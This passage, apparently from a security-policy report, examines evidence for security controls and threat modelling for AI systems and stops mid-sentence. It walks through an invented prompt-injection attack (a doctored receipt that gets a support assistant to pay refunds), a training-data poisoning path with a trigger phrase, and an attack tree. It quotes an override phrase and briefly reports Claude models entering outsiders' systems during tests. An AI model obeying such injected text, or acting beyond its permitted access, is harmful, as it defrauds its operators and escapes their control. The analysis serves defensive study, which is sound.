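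Commercial interests affect much of this evidence. Microsoft was evaluating its own login system, and a vendor is unlikely to publish a study finding its product useless. Woods and Seymour are both affiliated with Coalition, the insurer whose data they use. They are somewhat reassured that the most effective measures are routine maintenance, which is hard to sell. That is a fair point, and an insurer also has good reason to find out what prevents claims.

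### Flaws in certified and compliant systems

These comparisons are less informative if certified firms don't follow the list. Rahaman, Wang and Yao (2020), in *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry*, tested this for the standard that card companies impose on anyone who handles card data. Most online shops qualify by filling in a questionnaire and passing a remote scan. The researchers built a working online shop with 35 planted flaws, 29 of which a remote scanner could in principle detect. They ordered scans from six companies, fixed only what each company required, and repeated the scan until the shop passed.

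All six companies certified the shop while it still had serious flaws. The most thorough left seven of the 29 flaws in place, and the least thorough left 25. None found either of two flaws that let an attacker send commands to the database through a login form. All six noticed that the database was open to connections from the internet, which is grounds for failure under the official guidelines, but four passed the shop anyway.

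The researchers then ran less intrusive tests on 1,203 live shopping and payment sites and found that 86 per cent had at least one flaw that should have prevented certification. They assumed the sites had passed a scan because banks require one, but didn't confirm this. The 86 per cent figure also depends heavily on one test, which 63 per cent of sites failed because they didn't check whether scripts loaded from elsewhere had been altered. Only 5 per cent had a database port open to the internet.

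These results are stronger evidence against the scanning companies than against the list. If many certified firms don't have the controls, comparing certified and uncertified firms may understate how much the controls would help.

In *Compliance Cautions*, Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues (2020) read three American standards line by line, covering federal tax data, payment cards and the electricity grid, and asked what could still go wrong at an organisation that complied perfectly. They identified 148 problems, including vague requirements and outdated technology. Four experts who worked with the standards assessed 49 of these. They confirmed 36 from their own experience, considered 10 plausible and rejected three. The researchers had favoured high-risk problems when choosing the 49, so the proportions may not hold for all 148.

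All four experts had seen auditors use the standards as line-by-line checklists. Stevens and colleagues also cite Target, an American retailer that auditors certified under the card standard in September 2013 and that suffered a massive breach that November. But the study didn't compare breach rates, and a standard with many gaps may still prevent many breaches.

### Average risk and coverage

A control list can work well on average even if there are cases like Target's. *Mind the security gap*, a dissertation on Cyber Essentials, notes high-profile compromises at British organisations that held the certificate at the time. In its 2022 review, the NCSC counted 28,989 certificates awarded that year. If certification cut a firm's yearly chance of a breach from 5 per cent to 1 per cent, about 290 of those holders would still suffer one.

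A fall in successful attacks does not show that every threat is covered. Let $n_t$ be the number of attempts at threat $t$ in a year, and $s_t$ the share that all the controls together stop. The number of successful attacks is $\sum_t n_t(1 - s_t)$, which depends mostly on the common threats. Suppose the invented support company faces 96 attacks a year that use stolen passwords or known software flaws, and four that use doctored receipts. Its ten controls stop 90 of the 96 and none of the four. Successful attacks fall from 100 to 10, but every doctored receipt still produces a refund.

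The average may not last either, because attackers adapt. If word spreads and fraudsters send 40 receipts the next year, the company will suffer 46 successful attacks with the same controls.

A government that wants fewer breaches nationwide, or an insurer with thousands of policies, can reasonably rely on averages. But a customer who gives one supplier access to private records needs to know about particular threats, and so does a developer guarding model weights, since it can't undo a theft.

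### How far the evidence applies to AI

Much of this evidence applies to the ordinary computers and accounts that AI systems depend on. Some of the AI incidents disclosed in 2026 involved ordinary weaknesses, such as the Indian company's plain-text passwords and the platform flaw that gave contractors a key to Anthropic's models. A few disclosed cases can't show how common such weaknesses are, but they are no reason for AI companies to neglect basic security controls.

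The evidence applies much less to attacks that work through what a model reads or learns. Woods and Seymour note that none of the controls they reviewed would stop criminals from using generative AI to impersonate a company's leaders, because this fraud doesn't depend on breaking into the company's network. The doctored receipt doesn't depend on a break-in either, so a company that installs updates within a day and has no unnecessary ports open is as exposed to it as any other.

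Insurers could eventually study controls against prompt injection as Marsh studied hardening, but they would need many customers and several years. In one study by the insurer At-Bay, the overall claims frequency was 0.12 per cent. At that rate, 10,000 customers would produce about 12 claims, too few to compare many controls. DSIT's 2024 evaluation relied on claims from 2022. A two-year delay is tolerable for firewalls, but an AI developer may replace a model several times in that period.

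Incident reports arrive sooner and sometimes identify a missing control. For example, the Claude models that entered outsiders' systems were running without their usual cyber safeguards, but we can't tell from this how many of the intrusions the safeguards would have prevented. Anthropic found no evidence of worrying misuse in the months when its weapons filters were off for contractors, but the filters may still be useful because they are meant to stop something very rare.

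Even a large collection of incident reports would lack a comparison group of companies that had no incident. Suppose 80 per cent of the companies whose AI agents paid money to fraudsters had no human approval for payments. That would be strong evidence for human approval if only 20 per cent of all companies with AI agents that make payments lacked it, but no evidence if 80 per cent did. India's six-hour reporting rule can supply the figure for defrauded companies but not the figure for all companies. Insurers already ask every customer about its controls, so they could begin to fill this gap by adding questions about AI agents.

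## How are threats to machine learning systems identified, and how complete are the lists?

A company has to work out what might go wrong with its AI system before insurers have collected claims, largely from the system's design. This is the purpose of threat modelling. *On the usefulness of LLM-generated threat descriptions* (Verreydt, Van Landuyt and colleagues) presents it as four questions: what the team is building, what can go wrong, what the team will do about it, and whether it did a good enough job. The last question is the hardest because the team can't see which threats it missed.

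### From a diagram to a list

A team usually goes through five steps:

1. Draw a data flow diagram, which shows the people and services outside the system, the processes that do the work, the stores that hold data, and the flows between them.
2. Mark the trust boundaries, where data or requests pass from somebody the company trusts less to something it trusts more.
3. Ask what could go wrong at each part of the diagram, especially at the boundaries.
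4. Decide what to do about each threat: prevent it, limit the damage, accept the risk or remove the feature.
5. Check whether the diagram matches the real system and whether each threat has an answer.

The second step is harder than it looks for the invented support assistant. The boundary between the customer and the company is obvious, but there should also be one between an uploaded receipt and the model that reads it, because a stranger wrote the receipt even though it sits in the company's own storage. Microsoft's *Complete AI threat modeling* recommends a diagram that shows how the software assembles the model's prompt, which tools the model can use, where outside data comes in and where people approve actions. It also recommends treating all external input as untrusted and keeping it separate from the system's instructions.

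### STRIDE

STRIDE is the best-known way to carry out the third step. According to *Advanced Security Threat Modelling for Blockchain-Based FinTech Applications* (2023), Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg developed it in 1999 and Microsoft adopted it in 2002. Its name comes from the initials of six threat categories.

| Category | What the attacker does | Example from the support assistant (invented) |
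|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Poses as another user or program | A thief logs in as an employee |
| Tampering | Changes data or software without permission | Someone alters a software library |
| Repudiation | Denies having done something | A customer denies having received a refund |
| Information disclosure | Obtains private information | One customer reads another's records |
| Denial of service | Makes the system unavailable | Someone floods the assistant with files |
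| Elevation of privilege | Gains powers reserved for others | A customer gets to use the assistant's power to pay refunds |

Some categories apply only to certain parts of a diagram. *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, by Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen, gives the usual scheme. People and services outside the system can be spoofed or repudiate their actions, data stores and data flows are open to tampering, information disclosure and denial of service, and processes are open to all six categories. Suppose the assistant's diagram has three outside parties, three processes, four data stores and twelve flows. The team then has $3 \times 2 + 3 \times 6 + 4 \times 3 + 12 \times 3 = 72$ combinations to consider. For each one, it consults a tree of more specific threats and discards those that don't apply.

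The next table shows how a team might reach the six threats in the invented example this way.

| Threat (invented example) | STRIDE question that leads to it | What the team also has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen staff password | Could someone pose as an employee? | Nothing unusual |
| Dishonest employee | Could an employee disclose records, or deny having done so? | That staff count as possible attackers |
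| Compromised software library | Could someone tamper with the assistant's software? | Where the software comes from |
| One customer extracting another's data | Could the assistant disclose private records? | That a model may reveal anything in its context or training data |
| Prompt injection through a retrieved document | Could a customer gain the assistant's powers? | That a model may obey text it was only supposed to read |
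| Poisoned fine-tuning data | Could someone tamper with the past conversations? | That customers write the training data, and planted examples may change the model |

A competent security engineer should find the stolen password and the dishonest employee, and should also find the compromised library if the diagram includes the software's suppliers. The engineer would probably see that customer records could leak, but might look for a fault in the database instead of a cleverly worded question to the model.

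A team can easily miss prompt injection and poisoning even when it asks the right questions. An engineer may ask whether an outsider could tamper with a stored receipt or past conversations, correctly answer no, and stop there, even though outsiders wrote much of the text in both.

The team can also use STRIDE to find threats that the company's list lacks. Information disclosure applies to every data flow and data store, so the team would quickly find the tapped connection and the stolen disk, which the company's two kinds of encryption address. Considering denial of service, the team would see that a customer could upload thousands of long documents and run up the bill for the rented model, which none of the company's ten controls would clearly prevent.

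The method is poorly suited to finding threats that come from the assistant itself. The diagram shows the assistant as a process, so the team asks what an attacker could do to it, but not what it might do without any attacker, as the Claude models did when they entered outsiders' systems during tests. A team could address this by drawing the assistant a second time, as an outside party that the company doesn't fully trust.

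### Starting from assets or from the attacker's goal

Lara Mauri and Ernesto Damiani adapted STRIDE to machine learning as STRIDE-AI, which starts from the assets of a learning pipeline, such as raw data, labelled examples and the trained model. For each asset, the analyst asks how it could fail and which security property the failure would break, then finds the STRIDE category that threatens that property. This makes poisoning easier to find, because an analyst who asks how the store of past conversations could fail as *training data* will probably think of misleading examples, whether or not anyone broke in to plant them.

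Attack trees, which Bruce Schneier described in 1999, start from the attacker's goal. *ThreatForest* (2026) explains that the analyst divides the goal into sub-goals joined by OR, where any one is enough, or by AND, where the attacker needs them all. For a fraudster who wants money from the invented company, part of the tree might look like this:

- Get a refund that isn't owed (any one of the following)
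  - Use a doctored receipt, at $20 (all of the following)
    - Open a customer account
    - Hide an instruction in the receipt
    - Have the model follow it
  - Use a staff account, at $500 (all of the following)
    - Steal a password, at $200
    - Get past the second login factor, at $300
  - Bribe an employee, at $2,000
  - Poison the training data, at $3,000 (all of the following)
    - Hold many conversations that contain an odd phrase
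    - Wait for the company to fine-tune the model on them
    - Use the phrase to ask for a refund

The costs are invented, but they show how to calculate with a tree. The cost of an AND is the sum of its parts, and the cost of an OR is that of its cheapest branch, so this goal costs $20. If the team hadn't thought of the doctored receipt, it would have put the cost at $500. An incomplete tree is dangerous because leaving out a branch can only make the system look harder to attack than it is.

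There is little evidence about which method finds the most threats. *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models* (2024) mentions an experiment in which people found more threats with attack trees than with misuse cases (written accounts of how someone could abuse a function), but the difference was not statistically significant. Mbaka and Tuma (2022), in *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants*, note that earlier experiments were inconclusive on some measures, which left practitioners with little evidence for choosing a technique.

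### The public catalogues

A team without machine learning knowledge can gain some from public catalogues of attacks. The three main catalogues have different inclusion rules, so they omit different attacks.

The entries in MITRE ATLAS come from observed attacks and from demonstrations by researchers and red teams. This keeps out pure speculation, but it means a technique can't appear until somebody has used it or shown that it works.

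NIST's AI 100-2, last revised in 2025, is a taxonomy of attacks drawn largely from research. It sorts attacks by the attacker's goal, knowledge and access, and a team can use these categories to look for threats that nobody has recorded. For the support assistant, the team could imagine an attacker who can only type messages, then one who can upload files, then one whose text ends up in the training data, and ask what each could disrupt, corrupt or learn. NIST doesn't claim that the taxonomy is exhaustive.

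OWASP, the software security organisation, publishes a list of ten main risks for applications built on language models and another for AI agents. Volunteer experts choose the entries. A list of ten is convenient for training and setting priorities, but its fixed length means that some risks are left out. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (September 2026) uses the 2025 edition of the language-model list and warns that both the list and the threats change quickly. It also matches OWASP's risks to older kinds of attack, and acknowledges that other researchers might match them differently. Companies make the same kind of judgement when they compare their own threats with a catalogue.

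Chang, Saade and colleagues (2025), in *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report*, compared the catalogues on seven dimensions. They concluded that ATLAS and OWASP don't cover harmful content or attacks through images and sound, and that NIST covers both only partly. For attacks involving several agents or their tools, they gave ATLAS a "No" and the other two a "Partial". Their own framework got a "Yes" on all seven dimensions. Cisco sells security products and was judging alternatives to its own framework, and the "No" seems harsh because ATLAS has long included attacks through a language model's plugins. Still, the comparison is a useful warning against relying on one catalogue. For example, a company whose assistant accepts photographs of receipts should look beyond OWASP's ten entries to find the ways an instruction can be hidden in a picture.

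### How many threats do people miss?

In a study published in 2015, Scandariato and colleagues measured how much people overlook when they use STRIDE. They asked 57 master's students in computer science to analyse a digital publishing system for newspapers. In the first two years of the study, 41 students worked in ten teams. They had three lectures, a four-hour lab session and about ten days to finish at home, and the average team spent 25 hours on the task. The students also had Microsoft's catalogue of twelve threat trees.

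The average team found 21 correct threats and overlooked 39. Its recall, the share of applicable threats that it found, was 36 per cent. In the third year, four more teams analysed a version of the system that had some security controls, and their average recall was 31 per cent. About a fifth to a quarter of the threats that the students listed were incorrect.

Results varied widely between teams. One team found 53 threats and missed two, while another found eight and missed 52. Teams that spent longer didn't find significantly more. The students considered the method fairly easy, and both their questionnaires and the final exams suggested that they didn't realise how much they had missed. The confidence of a threat model's writers may therefore be a poor guide to its completeness.

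Professionals might do better than students, although the researchers point out that many practitioners at Microsoft had at most two hours' training in threat modelling, less than the students had. A more basic limit is that the researchers counted missed threats against Microsoft's trees. They accepted a threat as correct only if it clearly matched an entry in a tree, so teams got no credit for new ones. The 36 per cent is therefore the share of *known* kinds of threat that the teams found, and nobody measured how many threats were missing from the trees.

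The exercise seemed to help. Before using STRIDE, the third-year teams assumed that the system had some way of checking users' identities. Afterwards they required passwords that are hard to guess, sessions that expire and monitoring for suspicious logins. There were only four teams and no comparison group, so some of the improvement may have come from spending longer thinking about the system.

### Researchers' attacks and real systems

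Threat lists can also describe attackers inaccurately. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) examined the six most studied attacks on machine learning, including poisoning and model stealing. They surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry to find out whether outsiders have the access these attacks require.

All six attacks were possible against some of the systems, but researchers tended to assume too much access. In an earlier survey of 16 papers on poisoning, 13 assumed that the attacker could alter 10 to 30 per cent of the training data, and the others assumed more. In industry, 72 per cent of participants said that outsiders had no access to their training data. Researchers had also concentrated on attacks that need a moderate number of queries to the model. In most papers on one kind of attack, the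 attacker needed between 100 and 1,000 queries, but only 5 per cent of participants reported allowing a number in that range. Far more participants allowed no queries, fewer than 100, or an unlimited number.

A company could use these results to remove some threats from its list, but it should be careful about removing poisoning. More than 40 per cent of the participants who kept their training data closed had taken some of it from public sources, where an attacker might have altered it. Almost half of all participants fine-tuned someone else's models, which might already contain a hidden flaw.

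Grosse and colleagues also found that in about a tenth of cases, outsiders could see a model's outputs but couldn't choose its inputs, and that researchers had hardly studied how to steal a model under those conditions. The survey took place between April and July 2023 and excluded people who worked only with services like ChatGPT. It is therefore weak evidence about companies that rent a language model and give it tools, as the invented company does.

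### Language models as threat modellers

Several teams have tested whether a language model could do this work. In some trials, the models only had to sort threats they were given into the STRIDE categories, which is easier than finding them. *LLMs' Suitability for Network Security* (2025) tested five models on threats to 5G telephone networks, and the best accuracy was 72 per cent. *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models* (Pourhanifeh, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy, 2026) tested 52 configurations of eight models on the same kind of task. Larger models generally did better, but not consistently or by enough to make them reliable.

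In *A comparative benchmark study of LLM-based threat elicitation tools*, Mollaeefar, Raciti and colleagues (2025) tested six tools on the harder task of finding threats. They compared 56 threat models that the tools had produced for two systems with biometric login against the work of human novices and experts. The tools performed poorly, especially on the threats that experts had found. This is a serious weakness in a tool meant to replace an expert, because a company would probably have found the obvious threats anyway.

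Much of what the tools write is also generic. Verreydt and colleagues give the example of a tool that listed a piece of advice, to log all login attempts, as a threat. They argue that a useful threat description identifies the flaw in the design, explains why it matters and fits the system. The eight experts who judged the output of *Auspex* (2025), another such tool, mostly agreed that its threats were realistic. But experts who judge whether the listed threats are realistic may not notice that others are missing.

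*Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications* (Adamov, Fucci and colleagues, 2026) reports much better results. The researchers used two practice applications built with known security flaws and counted how many of the flaws each tool anticipated from diagrams and descriptions. One was a mock bank with 63 flaws, ten of them in an AI customer-support feature. Microsoft's free threat modelling tool, which applies STRIDE by fixed rules, anticipated 35 of the 63 and none of the ten AI flaws. The researchers' own tool, ThreMoLIA, used the language model GPT-5 with several catalogues, including ATLAS and OWASP's lists. It anticipated 58 flaws, including all ten AI flaws, when the researchers combined the results of two differently prompted runs.

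The result for Microsoft's tool is more trustworthy than ThreMoLIA's score. It is also consistent with the STRIDE result for the support assistant, since both methods lack knowledge of machine learning and missed the threats that depend on it. ThreMoLIA's makers ran their own test, used only two applications, and didn't count false alarms, so a tool could have scored 100 per cent by listing every imaginable threat. GPT-5 may also have seen both applications in its training data, although the researchers changed the names. Developers have released stronger models since these trials, so the poor results in the other studies may be out of date.

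### Why inspection can't prove a list complete

Even a careful auditor can't prove that a list of threats is complete by reading it, because the proof would have to show that no other threat exists. The studies above all had to compare the list with a second one, drawn from Microsoft's threat trees, the work of human experts or a set of planted flaws, and the second list can have gaps too. *Extracting Threats from System Descriptions with LLMs* tested three language models on 24 system descriptions with 745 known threats. The models were less thorough and reliable than experts, but they found some plausible threats that weren't among the 745.

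Broad categories don't make a list of threats complete. Almost any attack fits one of STRIDE's six categories, and prompt injection would have fitted under elevation of privilege in 1999. But nobody could have put it on a useful list before there were programs that follow instructions found in ordinary text. A team can cover all six categories for every part of its diagram and still not know about a particular attack path.

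A team can, however, gather evidence that few threats are missing. One way is to have two teams work separately and compare their lists. If the teams find $n_1$ and $n_2$ threats, with $m$ in common, a rough estimate of the total is

$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

because, if the searches are independent, the second team should find the same share of the first team's threats as of all the threats. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in the same way. A large overlap suggests that little remains to be found, and a small one suggests that both teams have missed a lot.

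The results of Adamov and colleagues show the weakness of assuming independence. Their two runs on the mock bank predicted 54 and 52 flaws, and 58 between them, so 48 were common to both. The formula gives $54 \times 52 / 48 = 58.5$ flaws in total, which suggests that the runs missed about half a flaw, but they missed five. Both runs used the same model and the same diagrams, so they were presumably prone to missing some of the same flaws.

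Human teams can have this problem too. In *Finding Security Threats That Matter* (2019), a case study in the car industry, two teams used different versions of STRIDE on one system. One found four high-priority threats, and the other found those four plus four more. Estimating the total from the overlap gives $4 \times 8 / 4 = 8$, which would be too low if both teams tended to find the easier threats. The invented company would learn more by pairing its security engineers with someone who builds language models than by hiring a second group of security engineers.

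If a team enumerates threats systematically and records an answer for each of the 72 combinations in its diagram, a reviewer can see that it considered, for example, tampering with the past conversations. The reviewer can also challenge an answer such as "no outsider has access". The enumeration is only as good as the diagram and the knowledge behind the questions. *A LINDDUN-based Privacy Threat Modeling Framework for GenAI* (2026) describes applying LINDDUN, a method similar to STRIDE but for privacy, to systems built on generative AI. The general version had gaps, so the researchers had to add threats from the research literature.

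Records of past incidents can reveal threats that a team has overlooked. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) reports that the AI Incident Database contained 1,366 distinct incidents in March 2026. Many did not involve an attacker, such as the one in which a self-driving car killed a pedestrian. Contributors can record an attacker's intent, but they usually leave such optional fields empty, so a company would have to pick out the relevant cases by hand. AVID, a database of AI vulnerabilities, had only 40 vulnerabilities and ten reports, and many attacks go unreported.

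Suppose the invented company took 50 relevant incidents at random and found that its list covered all of them. If 6 per cent of such incidents fell outside the list, the chance of this result would be $0.94^{50}$, or about 4.5 per cent. The company could be fairly confident that its list covers most attacks of the kinds people report. But it would have learned little about attacks that victims don't notice or that nobody has tried yet. Poisoning could easily go unnoticed, since the victim sees only a model that pays some refunds it shouldn't.

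All this evidence describes the system as it was on the day of the analysis. Microsoft describes threat modelling for AI as continuing work, not a one-time checklist. Besides regular reviews like those HITRUST requires, a good rule lists the system changes that require a new look at the threat model. For the support assistant, these would include a new tool, a new source of documents, the first round of fine-tuning and a higher refund limit. For instance, if the company lets the assistant change delivery addresses, a doctored receipt could redirect somebody's parcel, a threat that earlier analyses would not have included. The developer of the rented model can also change it without any action by the company, so the company needs a contract that requires the developer to report such changes.

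## What does a table matching controls to threats prove?

Once a company has a list of threats, it can make a table showing which controls should act on which threats. Security teams call this table a mapping. It supplies the relation $R$ from the first section, the pairs of controls and threats, but usually not the strength of any pair. Several organisations publish mappings for AI systems. A company can copy one into its security plan in an afternoon, so it matters how its makers decided what to put in each cell.

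### MITRE's SAFE-AI

American federal agencies generally choose their controls from SP 800-53, which NIST had not revised for AI by April 2025. That month MITRE, the non-profit that maintains ATLAS, published *SAFE-AI* (Kressel, Perrella and colleagues, 2025), its own guide to the controls that matter most for AI systems. *SAFE-AI* lists 40 threats and divides an AI system into four elements: the environment (such as networks and storage), the AI platform (the software), the model and the data. Its table lists the relevant SP 800-53 controls for each threat, grouped by element, with further columns for the residual risk and a related ATLAS technique. The guide marks 100 controls as potentially affected by AI.

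NIST proposed its own AI overlays in August 2025. An overlay adapts the catalogue to one kind of system, such as an assistant built on a language model. It helps an organisation choose controls, but the organisation still has to work out the threats to its own system.

Dividing the system into elements is useful because the same control can mean different things in different parts of the system. "Least privilege", for example, might limit which employees can open the training data, or which tools a chat assistant can use. The rows are less consistent, since "backup capability limitations" is a weakness that involves no attacker, while "insider threats" is a type of attacker with no description of the attack.

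The number of controls also varies greatly from row to row:

| Row in SAFE-AI | Environment | Platform | Model | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of models | 4 | 5 | 9 | 1 |
| Model poisoning | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Data poisoning | 2 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Indirect prompt injection | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 |

Kressel and colleagues use "loss of models" to mean that an attacker destroys or corrupts a model. The row for this threat has 19 entries but only ten different controls, because several are repeated. Most of them restrict who can reach or change the model, or record what those people do. None is a backup. The 100 controls include system backup, but the table lists it in the row about backup limitations instead. If an attacker got past the access controls and deleted the model, no control in this row, the fullest of the four, would restore it. According to the residual-risk column, corruption could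 also go undetected, yet the row omits the catalogue's control for checking the integrity of software and information, which the table lists against backdoors.

The "model poisoning" row has the opposite problem. It lists only a supply-chain control, so the threat looks almost unaddressed. But the description beside it recommends controlling access to models and data, testing continually, and recording normal performance so that staff can notice changes. The residual-risk column discusses how far access controls help, although the row lists no access controls among its entries. The row is therefore sparse partly because of how the compilers filled in the table. An agency that copied only the control columns would miss most of the table's advice on this threat.

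The "data poisoning" row has a less obvious problem. Three of its four cells contain the control that protects data in transit, usually by encryption. This makes sense if the attacker alters training data as it crosses a network. In the invented example, however, the fraudsters write their planted phrase into ordinary support conversations, so it arrives intact even when the data is encrypted. The support company could truthfully claim this control in all three cells and remain just as exposed to the fraudsters' attack. "Data poisoning" covers several attack paths, but a control that blocks one of them gets credit for the whole row. A company can fix this by giving each path its own row.

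The doctored receipt belongs under "indirect prompt injection", which has six controls, all for the platform. Least privilege could help a great deal if it capped the refunds the assistant can pay, and so could input validation if it examined uploaded files as well as typed messages. Reviewing audit records might reveal the fraud afterwards. Protection against malicious code would probably find nothing, since the receipt contains only a sentence of plain English, and restricting who can change the system wouldn't prevent a fraud that requires no change to it. Whether monitoring helps depends on what the company monitors for. Human approval, which would limit the loss most directly, appears only in the text of other rows, such as the one on AI components with excessive permissions.

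The residual-risk column is the best part of the table. For prompt injection, Kressel and colleagues admit that an instruction can come from any uncontrolled source of data, and that a prompt may work without looking malicious. Few suppliers are as frank in their lists. But the column describes only what kind of risk remains, not how large it is, so an organisation can't use it to decide whether the risk is acceptable.

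### Interviews as evidence for a cell

An organisation that adopts the table still has to show that it has the controls. SAFE-AI helps with this by giving assessors a long set of interview questions, each with an expected answer that has blanks for the details.

Some of these answers assume what the assessor needs to find out. One question is how the organisation approves access to the chat function "to mitigate direct prompt injections". The expected answer repeats those words and leaves a blank for the method. If a manager at the support company wrote "customer login" in the blank, the answer would state that customer login mitigates prompt injection, although the fraudster has a customer login. The manager would only have named a control, because the claim that it works against the threat is already in the form's wording.

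For event logging, a better question is how staff would use the records to reconstruct an incident. Someone who has never tried will find this hard to answer, and the assessor can follow up by picking a real refund and asking to see its whole history.

Interviews are weak evidence that a control works, according to the auditing standard AS 2201. They are better at revealing gaps. If two engineers give different accounts of which files the filter reads, the assessor learns of a disagreement that a policy document would not show. MITRE also presents the questions as a supplement to the usual assessment procedures, so assessors can still inspect and test.

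### Google's risk mapping

Google's Secure AI Framework (SAIF) has a shorter mapping. *Controls* describes 24 controls, the risks each can address, and whether the company that creates the model or the company that uses it can implement the control. This last item helps a company that rents a model see which controls to ask the developer about.

Google matches 16 of the controls to particular risks. It matches another seven, including red teaming, incident response and staff education, to "All", and one to "Will vary". Every risk therefore has at least seven controls listed beside it, whatever the risk is. The table lists eight controls for denial of service, but only one of them, managing access to the application, is specific to that risk. It lists ten for prompt injection, of which three are specific.

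Incident response helps with any incident, but a control listed in every row doesn't show which threats are well defended and which are neglected. It is useful to cross out those controls first and see what is left.

Even a specific entry may not suit a particular system. Google lists "Agent User Control" as a control for rogue actions, the risk that an AI agent does something it shouldn't. The control requires the user's approval before an agent changes the user's data or acts on the user's behalf. This would protect an honest customer whose assistant had read a malicious web page. But in the invented example the user is the fraudster, who would approve the refund. The company needs approval from one of its own employees, and a general table can't show this because who should approve depends on who the attacker is.

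### How coverage percentages are made

Some organisations reduce a mapping to one number. The usual method is to take a list of $n$ items, judge what share $w_i$ of each item the controls address, and average the results:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i$$

The result depends on what the items are, how finely the list divides them and who decides the shares. It describes threats only if the items are threats, and often they aren't.

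The Cloud Security Alliance's AI Controls Matrix contains 243 controls for organisations that build or use AI. Open Security Architecture's *CSA AI Controls Matrix v1.0.3* compares this matrix with SP 800-53 and reports an average coverage of 74.4 per cent. This means that, in the assessors' opinion, the controls in SP 800-53 address about three-quarters of what the matrix requires. It does not measure how well SP 800-53 covers threats to AI, because the calculation does not include attacks. The figure also does not depend on what an organisation has implemented, so it would be the same for one that had implemented all of SP 800-53 and one that had implemented none of it.

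The precision is misleading too. Open Security Architecture sorts the 243 items into bands:

| Number of items in the band | Lowest possible score | Highest possible score |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1% | 39% |
| 43 | 40% | 64% |
| 161 | 65% | 84% |
| 37 | 85% | 100% |

The average would be about 63 per cent if every item were at the bottom of its band, and about 83 per cent if every item were at the top. Assessors could therefore agree on the band for every item and still have averages that differ by up to about 20 percentage points.

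A plain average also gives each item the same weight, so automatic screen locks count as much as preventing and detecting data poisoning. The matrix has 21 items on encryption and key management, and 13 on model security. Dividing the list this way favours SP 800-53, which is strong on keys and screen locks, both familiar problems long before language models.

Some of the printed reasons don't fit the items they are meant to explain. Under "Data Poisoning Prevention & Detection", the explanation is about personal information and the stated gap is about synthetic data. Under "Guardrails", the gap is about threat intelligence. Under "Robustness against Adversarial Attack", the text is about who may access the model. The explanations may have been written for a different version of the matrix, but readers still can't rely on the judgements for the items that matter most for AI.

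Open Security Architecture calls its weightings an "informed estimate" and advises readers to have qualified assessors check them. An agency that already follows SP 800-53 could still use the comparison to find the items in the newer matrix that need more work. For that purpose, the notes on each item are more helpful than the average.

Percentages of *gaps* have the same weakness. In *Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities*, Madhavan and colleagues (2025) examined three AI governance frameworks, identified 136 concerns, and reported that NIST's AI Risk Management Framework fails to address 69.23 per cent of the risks they identified. That is a percentage of the risks the researchers found, not of all the risks that exist, and it depends on how they divided them. If nine of 13 risks were unaddressed, for example, splitting one of the four addressed risks in two would lower the figure from 69.23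 to 64.29 per cent with no change to the framework. The individual concerns may well be sound, and people revising the frameworks could use them, but the percentage adds little.

### What happened with ATT&CK

Security teams have more experience with ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer networks and the model for ATLAS. MITRE has published tables that match SP 800-53 controls to ATT&CK techniques. FedRAMP, the US government's programme for approving cloud services, has scored controls by how much they help to protect against, detect or respond to those techniques. The scores can help an organisation decide which controls to prioritise, because they show which ones act on many techniques. But experts assign the scores by judging each control as it is written in SP 800-53, and a company may run that control much better or worse.

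Companies that sell detection software also advertise how many ATT&CK techniques their products cover. In *How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?*, Virkud and colleagues (2024) studied the detection rules of three commercial products and one set of rules written by volunteers. They found that many techniques can't realistically become detection rules, so full coverage isn't a sensible target. They also compared the techniques that the products' makers had assigned to 37 specific threats, each of which at least two of the products could detect, and found that the labels often disagreed. Two products advertised as covering the same technique may therefore detect different attacks.

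A technique is a broad category, and the maker of a product with one rule for one version of it can claim to cover the whole category. The same will be true of ATLAS. A filter that recognises the words "ignore your previous instructions" detects some prompt injections, so its maker could mark the technique as covered. But the filter would miss the fraudster's white text, which only asks for a refund.

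### When the mapping is the validation

Researchers sometimes offer a mapping as proof that a defence works. In *Securing Agentic AI Systems*, Arora and Hastings (2025) propose a seven-layer framework for AI agents, with layers such as data security, access management, and monitoring and audit. To validate it, they list twelve ATLAS tactics (an attacker's broad aims, such as gaining access or avoiding detection) and, beside each, the one or two layers that should deal with it. They conclude that the mapping helps confirm that the framework addresses attackers' tactics effectively.

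This reasoning is close to circular. Arora and Hastings chose the layers after reviewing research on threats to AI, compared them with a catalogue of threats to AI, and decided for themselves whether the two matched. They do not report trying any attack on a system built according to the framework. The comparison is also not a useful validation because it could hardly have failed. The layers are so broad that it is hard to imagine a tactic without a match, since "monitoring and audit" could apply to almost any tactic.

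A table can match a control to a threat that the control cannot fully detect. Arora and Hastings match the monitoring and audit layer to reconnaissance, in which attackers gather information about their target. But in the ATLAS table that MITRE reproduces in SAFE-AI, reconnaissance includes searching for the victim's published research, and no monitoring system can observe a stranger reading a paper at home.

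The validation also omits three of the 14 tactics in the same ATLAS table: resource development, access to the model, and the staging of attacks on machine learning. The last two are the tactics specific to machine learning. The validation includes one tactic, command and control, that isn't in the table. All twelve tactics in the validation apply equally to ordinary computer networks, so much the same mapping could have been made for a network with no AI. Arora and Hastings call the exercise preliminary, and it would have been a reasonable way to look for a missing layer, but it gives no evidence that the layers they have would stop an attack.

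### Grading the cells

A mapping is more informative when its cells contain grades instead of ticks. *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (Huang, Halak and Kang, 2026) presents a graded mapping that anyone can recalculate. An assessor looks for evidence of each control in a project's files and scores it from 0 (missing) to 3 (strong). Fixed rules combine these scores into a strength for each ATLAS mitigation, a general type of defence, and then into a rating of how feasible each attack technique is for an attacker, from 0 (least feasible) to 3 (highly feasible).

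For each mitigation, the rules distinguish mandatory controls, all of which the project needs, from compensating controls, which can replace one another. The strength of the mitigation is

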